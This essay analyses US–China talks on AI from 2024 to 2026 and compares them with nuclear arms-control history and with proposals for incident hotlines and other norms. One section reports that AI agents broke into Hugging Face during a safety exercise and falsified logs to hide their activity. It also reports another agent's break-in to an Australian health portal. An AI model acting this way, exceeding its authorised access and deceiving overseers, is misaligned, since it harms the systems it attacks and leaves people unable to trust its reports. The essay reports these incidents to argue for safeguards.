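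Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A developer with good backups could start again. To deter a state, sabotage would also have to leave it worse off than before it tried. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and insiders and hackers could still get in. This is a good answer for data centres, but it does less to explain how a saboteur would destroy an algorithm that many researchers already know.

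The greatest danger is escalation, and the example can illustrate how a government might weigh it. If D is 100, a state that lets its rival race to victory expects a payoff of −15. If sabotage always worked and restored mutual restraint, the state would expect 42.5, which is 57.5 better. But if a nuclear war would lower its payoff by 1,000, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the chance of starting one was below about 6 percent.

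Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They allow that either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the other's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and reach an understanding that neither side will fortify them, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. These precautions would be useful, but most require the rivals to cooperate.

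### The war the United States did not start

American officials considered a larger version of this idea after 1945. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell as another supporter of preventive strikes, but this simplifies his position. Between 1945 and 1948 he mainly wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, though he was prepared to fight if it refused.

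The pressure grew after the Soviet test of 1949. NSC 68, a review of American strategy that a group under Paul Nitze finished in April 1950, estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do terrible damage in a surprise attack. It still rejected a preventive war. It argued that American bombs probably would not force a surrender, that Soviet troops could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. It recommended a huge military build-up instead, but left open the option of striking first if a Soviet attack was about to begin.

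In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Truman disowned the idea and told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than his later statements suggest. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, he wrote to Dulles that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the idea of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. But Eisenhower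 asked a meeting of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, and by January 1955 his official policy ruled out both preventive war and attempts to provoke war.

These decisions count against MAIM, because the United States held back even though it had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and far more bombs than its rival after that. It also had a much clearer target than a computer program. An attack would be more dangerous now because both AI powers have nuclear weapons.

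But sabotage is a much smaller step than the war that Groves and Anderson had in mind, and the concern in NSC 68 about occupying armies has little bearing on it. China's bomb programme may be a closer comparison. American officials considered attacking it in the early 1960s, and the Kennedy administration raised the possibility of joint action with Moscow. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb a month later. States have been more willing to sabotage countries that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges but only delayed Iran's enrichment programme.

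A future president might decide differently from Truman and Eisenhower, who could let the Soviet arsenal grow because they expected their own bombs to go on deterring an attack. If a president believed that Chinese superintelligence would make American nuclear weapons useless, waiting would look much more dangerous than it did in 1954.

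## The talks between the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in California six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. Each side explained how its government handled the risks of AI, but they made no joint commitments. The Americans objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese to American restrictions on their AI industry.

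Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. This was easy to agree to because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The superpowers had found it easy to ban orbital bombs in the 1960s for a similar reason. Biden and Xi also didn't define "control". A president who orders a launch because an AI system has given him a false warning is still in control in the ordinary sense.

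### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks. But DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels for consultation uncertain.

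Asia Times (2026) cites a Reuters report of 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue, the first under Trump. The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were meeting about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the AI talks, after several on trade. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for incidents.

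Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two commitments in almost the same words and adds that the two countries' militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

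The governments disagreed about what to call the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. This small disagreement shows that the White House can describe Chinese politeness as agreement, which is a reason for caution when only one side reports a promise.

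The two governments may also disagree about what their general commitments mean. Both lists describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says fairness means rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". The White House offered no such definition, and an American policy of keeping the largest possible lead would clearly be unfair by Wang's definition.

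### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. They then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The break-in did more than any other event to make an incident channel look necessary. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

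Hugging Face and Australia are not rivals of the United States, so neither incident caused an international crisis. A similar attack on a Chinese power company might have caused one. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. Chinese officials would see American software, running on American computers, inside their network, and would have no obvious reason to believe that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack.

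But the attack can't fully explain the decision to talk. According to OpenAI's August report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Reuters knew about the planned dialogue by the next day, so officials had probably started work on it earlier. The attack more likely influenced what they talked about, since it showed that the two countries lacked something like a channel for incidents.

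People also give contradictory accounts of why the United States wanted talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump feels freer to approve them because he is confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times. Chinese commentators say that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports. Each explanation is flattering, or at least reassuring, to the side that the speaker expects to win. Whichever side is ahead, both governments would have a reason to talk, which is to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

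### Shenzhen

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would be a useful start because each side would have to say what it considers dangerous, though neither would be obliged to hold back a model that failed.

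Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

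The best-known promise from Shenzhen comes from a television interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

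| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next held by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, next held in November, and an incident channel |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Bessent: humans take part in any military decision by AI, and AI does not act alone in major operations | Xi: both sides should keep AI under human control |

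Bessent's two sentences also describe different rules. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a ship could not let its guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which navies have done for decades. A rule covering only "major" actions would allow this, and would also let a drone choose its own targets in a small engagement. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not forbid weapons that select targets themselves. The broader rule would change American practice a great deal, and it would be surprising if Trump had agreed to it without giving the Pentagon any instructions. The presidents probably meant something closer to the narrower rule.

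Even the narrower rule needs details. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments specify which decisions humans must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets takes part in the decision but adds little to it. Liao also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. It would be sensible for the two governments to write these scenarios together in the dialogue, because neither would have to reveal a weapon to do it.

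On the same day, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and the three issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals. Trump has wanted such negotiations since his first term, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

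### The November round and the G20

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, eight days after the summit, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. The report appeared before that date, so it doesn't show whether the round took place or what it achieved. According to the report, He and Bessent led the September round, and the preparations for November were part of the two countries' trade consultations.

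This is an unusual arrangement for a subject that includes runaway software and nuclear command. Diplomats and technology officials led the Geneva talks. Bessent and He have more influence with their presidents, and the trade talks give them a reason to keep meeting. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either side could be tempted to make safety talks a reward for concessions elsewhere. Palme warned against treating negotiation this way.

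Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami. They have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to decide on there, which may well take up most of their time. Whether they discuss AI more than briefly could depend on how much their officials have already settled. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

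### How Cold War rivals warned each other

Reporters often compare the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken many hours to send, decode and translate. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language, which avoided hasty oral translation and gave the reader time to think. Operators tested the line around the clock.

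The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying out only to help the ship. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so the Soviets could check his message against what they saw.

The 1963 hotline agreement did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to send a message, but a 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. The 1971 agreement is a closer model for AI incidents than the hotline, though it had the advantage that both sides could recognise a nuclear explosion.

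The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for everyday encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and they could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's ships. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them, usually without publicity. The agreement did not limit where either navy sailed or what it built. It did not prevent every collision, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But officers who expected to discuss an incident with their counterparts had a reason to avoid causing one.

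### What the AI channel has to settle

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would trigger the AI channel or what notice each side would give. Officials have to answer four questions, only some of which the hotline's designers faced.

In 1963 governments owned the nuclear weapons, but companies run frontier AI, so a government may not know about a serious incident unless the company reports it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents much faster, but those rules are mainly meant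 for victims of attacks and may not cover a developer whose agent attacks someone else.

The July attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source nine days later. If the victim had been Chinese, even a perfect hotline would have been of little use during those nine days, because the US government did not know it had anything to report. Faster detection inside companies might therefore reduce the danger more than a faster hotline between the two governments.

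The threshold for a warning is harder to set. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face attack had crossed from one country to the other, Triolo's trigger would have covered it, but Chan's might not have. But hackers break into computers every day, and a government that had to report every intrusion by an AI agent would soon stop trying, or would send so many notices that nobody read them. A reasonable compromise would be to report any agent that enters the other country's government networks or critical infrastructure, whether or not it has done harm.

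Chinese commentators have asked for more than this. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, classify incidents by severity, set a deadline for each notice, and set consequences for a government that fails to send one. The last proposal goes well beyond a hotline and seems hard to enforce, since neither side could easily show that the other had known about an incident and kept quiet.

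Who should answer depends on the incident. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions, who could compare network addresses and stop an agent without asking a minister. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both presidents. An incident that technical staff can handle can turn into one affecting nuclear command within minutes, so the staff would need a way to reach someone more senior at any hour.

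Secrecy is probably the hardest problem. A useful warning would explain how the agent got in, but the recipient could use that to break into similar systems. A warning without this detail might look like an excuse for spying. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. A first message could give only the time, the affected systems, whether the agent is still active and how to block it. The recipient could check much of that against its own records, as the Soviets checked Johnson's message. Falsified logs would make checking harder, and no message can prove that an attack was an accident.

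Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A warning can limit the damage from an incident, while better testing might prevent it. But the Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late.

### Why China has not always picked up

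A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it, and China's record is poor. The two countries have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that calls on the hotlines had gone unanswered. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

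This is partly because few Chinese officials will speak to a foreign government in a crisis before the top leaders have chosen a position, which takes time. Chinese officials also dislike the idea behind these lines. They argue that American ships and aircraft should not be close to China at all, and that rules for safe encounters encourage them to come, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. China also suspended several military talks in protest after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

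The second reason applies less to AI. Answering the telephone would not make American AI agents more likely to get loose in Chinese networks, and Chinese developers could cause an incident too. The other two reasons still apply. An agent can do a lot of damage in the hours officials spend waiting for instructions, and a government that breaks off contact to show anger may do so just when it needs information. Giving technical staff standing permission to exchange basic facts would reduce the delay. The September promise of a memorandum on military crisis communication is encouraging, but China has signed similar documents before.

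### Wider declarations on military AI

Other governments have tried to set rules for military AI without waiting for the United States and China. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed more detailed guidelines, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, and both the United States and China declined.

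The great powers dropped out as the text became more specific. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the governments' situation a prisoner's dilemma. That description fits military AI better than runaway agents, because an army might benefit from letting machines make faster decisions, but nobody benefits from an agent that won't obey anyone.

Votes at the United Nations follow a similar pattern. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which called for humans to keep control over decisions to use them. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had promised such control alongside Britain and France in 2022, and Biden had agreed on the principle with Xi. The United States therefore objected less to the rule's content than to its coming from the General Assembly,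 where states without nuclear weapons have most of the votes. That autumn it also voted with Russia against a resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one in 2024.

Russia has made no comparable public promise on nuclear decisions, and the Shenzhen declaration would have been an obvious place for one. If all three presidents had signed a sentence like the one from Lima, the existing commitment would have extended to Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, though the question of how to check compliance would have remained open.

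## What the precedents have in common, where AI differs, and which norms they support

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had affirmed that humans should control nuclear decisions and had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit AI itself. The earlier cases offer some guidance on how much further the two countries might go, but only where AI resembles atomic weapons or satellites in ways that mattered to negotiators at the time.

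| | Atomic bomb | Satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who builds it** | Governments | Governments, in the 1950s and 1960s | Mostly private companies |
| **Scarce input** | Uranium and the plants that process it | Large rockets | Advanced chips |
| **What a rival can see** | Test explosions and large plants | Launches and orbits, but not the cargo | Large data centres and released models, but not the work inside |
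| **Clear threshold** | The first explosion | The first orbit | None agreed |
| **How long a lead lasts** | Four years | Four months for the first satellite, under two years for the first spy satellite | About seven months so far, judging by tests |
| **Civilian value** | Electricity and medicine, from plants that do little else | Weather forecasts and communications | Very high, often from the same models that armies use |
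| **Can it harm its owner without an enemy?** | Yes, through accidents and fallout | Hardly | Yes, but experts disagree about how badly |

Negotiators can write rules only about what a rival can see. They can count large data centres, but Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that AI in a small one might uncover a rival's secrets while outsiders could see almost nothing. A limit on large training runs would not prevent this, because the danger comes from using a finished model.

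Civilian value also affects inspection. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's army. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast this with AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and give military AI recognisable features, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks.

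Vaynman and Volpe take one precedent from rockets. In the 1960s both superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. But the superpowers buried their missiles to protect them, so the example doesn't show that rivals will change their weapons to make inspection easier. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data. Researchers are trying to avoid that need with methods that confirm a computation without revealing it.

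The last row of the table gives the best reason to expect more cooperation over AI than over the bomb. A stored bomb does nothing unless someone uses it or has an accident with it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. If more capable AI could do the same on a larger scale, each country would face danger from its own companies as well as from its rival. But this danger will give a government little reason for restraint if it trusts its engineers to keep AI under control.

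### The argument over the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover domestic safety rules, international institutions, strategy between rival states, and early attempts to control a new technology. Hatz accepts the usual objections to the comparison, including that AI is software with uses throughout the economy and that people disagree about its dangers. But she argues that the comparison can still be useful as a source of concepts such as deterrence, as a record of approaches that failed, and as a way to make radical proposals easier to discuss.

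The warnings are probably the most useful of these, since a plan that requires one side to expose itself first can fail with any technology. Making radical proposals respectable is a more doubtful benefit, because people who want a crash programme can cite the Manhattan Project just as people who want international ownership of AI can cite the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Hatz's selection favours the analogy somewhat, because she included only works that examined nuclear history or theory in some depth and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded most critics who simply thought the comparison useless.

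Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2024) also defends a limited use of the comparison. He borrows the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps trying to persuade its rivals to respond. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to start, because it cares less than the other powers about military advantage. The Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear tests in 1958 gives this idea some support, since the United States and Britain joined within months. But the joint halt lasted less than three years, and a European concession would put less pressure on Washington or Beijing because neither sees Europe as its main rival.

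In *The National Insecurity of AI*, the political scientist Graham Allison thinks the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities, but he still finds "islands of shared interests" in the Cold War. Each superpower wanted to be the only one with the bomb. Failing that, it wanted as few others as possible to have it, so the two worked together to stop it from spreading. Allison also quotes Henry Kissinger's view that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. These observations support rules about who else gets AI and how governments control it, but they offer little hope for an agreement not to build it.

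In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Niall Ferguson (2026) argues for a more ambitious goal, a détente, or relaxation of tension, based on AI arms control. He writes that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their strategic weapons until they had caught up, but that China should talk now because it is behind and so vulnerable to an American attack. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and fears that China might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the supply of the best chips.

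Ferguson is right about when the superpowers limited their missiles, but his warning about China depends on a guess about how decisive a lead in AI would be. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Ferguson treats it as something like a new atomic bomb. But he also cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match it within six to 18 months. China has less reason to start a war over a lead that short, unless it believes the lead would be decisive.

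Pruet and colleagues explain why this belief matters. They imagine a country that is permanently behind its rival in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking the rival's AI programme. If more computing power brings only gradual improvements, the weaker country can tolerate being behind and has little reason to attack. If AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war. They do not claim to know which will happen. To show what fast progress could mean, they suppose that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and submarines that planners had expected to stay hidden might be detectable.

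This is an assumption about AI, and nuclear history cannot confirm it. The same is true of the political scientist James Fearon's claim, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, that even very advanced AI will not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He points to possible countermeasures and argues that no one could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. His reasons are persuasive, but Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders expected an American breakthrough, they might attack even if Fearon was right.

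Other claims have firmer historical support. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that spies got key ideas out of the wartime bomb project despite its strict security. Ord concludes that AI companies should not delay safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. The leaks are documented, but it is an assumption that AI companies will keep secrets no better.

### Five conditions for agreement

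The cases suggest that rivals reach agreement more easily when neither side expects to keep a monopoly, each can see from outside whether the other is complying, the rule is narrow, and neither has to disarm first. It also helps if a recent shock has made the shared danger vivid.

| | No lasting monopoly | Visible from outside | Narrow rule | Neither disarms first | Vivid shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
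| **Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed)** | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **IAEA statute, 1956 (agreed)** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **Full test ban, 1958–63 (failed)** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (agreed)** | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (agreed)** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A shock seems to be the weakest of the five conditions. No event made the danger of nuclear weapons more vivid than Hiroshima, yet the negotiations that followed it failed completely. The Soviet test of 1949 was also a shock, and it led to the hydrogen bomb. A disaster gives governments a reason to act quickly, but they may decide to arm. An AI disaster may therefore not bring Washington and Beijing together, although some people expect it to.

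All three agreements were narrow and required neither side to disarm first. The full test ban also treated both sides alike, but it would have ended tests that both countries' weapons laboratories valued. Neither side had a monopoly in any of the three agreements either, so with only five cases it is hard to tell how much each of these conditions mattered.

Visibility has the clearest exception, because the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspecting each other's satellites. A cheat would have gained little. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme. Whether a ban needs inspections therefore depends on how much a state could gain by cheating before its rival found out.

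The condition about monopoly also needs qualifying. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Ferguson similarly stresses that Moscow waited for parity. Yet the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles when it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and that treaty did not stop it from catching up. A weaker power may therefore accept rules while it is behind if they don't stop it from catching up. China is likely to judge AI agreements the same way, which makes a warning system much easier to agree on than a freeze on training.

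These cases all come from one rivalry, and conditions that seem to explain their outcomes are easy to find in hindsight. So the cases are better evidence about which AI agreements to try first than about whether any will succeed.

### How the nuclear taboo holds without a treaty

Some of the most important rules about nuclear weapons are not in any treaty. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although many American leaders in the 1950s expected these weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) attributes their non-use partly to a taboo, meaning a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first.

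The taboo grew despite American resistance. A worldwide protest movement and countries without the bomb spread the idea that any use of it was abhorrent, while the United States wanted to stay free to use it. The United States and other nuclear powers voted against United Nations resolutions that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. But governments accepted many smaller restrictions, such as nuclear-free zones and promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Tannenwald, each restriction added a place where a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb.

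Sceptics reply that governments held back because they feared retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, points to wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the Gulf War of 1991. Vietnam is an imperfect example because North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. Iraq had no such allies in 1991, but the United States was winning easily without nuclear weapons. These cases make it hard to believe that fear of retaliation explains all of this restraint, though they don't show how much the taboo added.

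Governments have also had to work to maintain the nuclear taboo. Allison reports that the CIA once put the odds of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine at 50-50, and he credits American diplomacy and cooperation with Xi for persuading Putin against it. The episode is an example of Washington and Beijing defending a norm together while competing over almost everything else.

Tannenwald's taboo forbids using a weapon but not owning one, which is its most important feature for AI. McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" differently, for the shame attached to governments that consider getting the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty and inspectors support that norm. A taboo on particular uses of AI could grow without either, but a taboo on building dangerous models probably could not, because a company could build one without outsiders knowing.

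Tannenwald also describes the nuclear taboo as a "bright line", meaning that everyone would know at once if a country crossed it. She notes that people had to create this line and then defend it when engineers designed smaller nuclear weapons that looked more usable. Many uses of AI have no such line yet. A taboo on one kind of weapon may also make others seem acceptable. For example, a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launches could make it easier to justify machines that choose conventional targets.

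### Six candidate norms

The table shows whether each of six possible norms meets the same conditions. In the last column, "no" means that no event has yet made the danger the norm addresses vivid.

| | No lasting monopoly | Visible from outside | Narrow rule | Neither disarms first | Vivid shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human decision on nuclear use** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Notice of serious incidents** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
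| **No AI attacks on nuclear command** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **Notice of very large training runs** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Limits on AI that improves itself** | Doubtful | No | No | Partly | Partly |

**Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands** is the norm with the best prospects, because Biden and Xi have already endorsed it. Its nearest technical precedent is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation. Allison points out that it was in the United States' interest for the Soviets to have such locks too. Control had been looser before the locks, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* notes that Eisenhower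 let some commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

One objection to this norm is that nobody can inspect a rival's launch system. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might also want a machine that could retaliate without them. But a machine can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so a government that automated its response for deterrence would have to announce it, which removes one of the main reasons to cheat in secret. The norm would be stronger if Russia joined and if the three governments agreed how much time and information a human needs to make a real decision.

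**Notice of serious incidents** is the norm most likely to come into regular use soon, because it takes nothing away from either side. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is the closest model. A government may prefer to hide an embarrassing incident, or may not know about it. But the victim of an attack can often see that something has happened and may later trace it, so a government that stays silent risks looking guilty. The norm will develop mainly through use, so early messages about minor incidents could be worth more than a detailed but untried agreement.

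**A ban on AI attacks on nuclear command** also has good precedents. The 1971 agreement required each superpower to tell the other about signs of interference with its missile warning systems. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, both promised not to interfere with the satellites and other instruments they used to check each other's compliance. A similar promise about AI would cover the computers and communications that leaders use to control nuclear weapons.

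The main difficulty is that some of these satellites and networks also serve conventional forces, so a commander would have a reason to attack them in a non-nuclear war. Software planted for spying can also look like preparation for sabotage. If Fearon is right that AI cannot make a nuclear first strike safe, the two governments would give up little by making this promise. They should make it, but it would probably be more reliable in peacetime than in a war over Taiwan.

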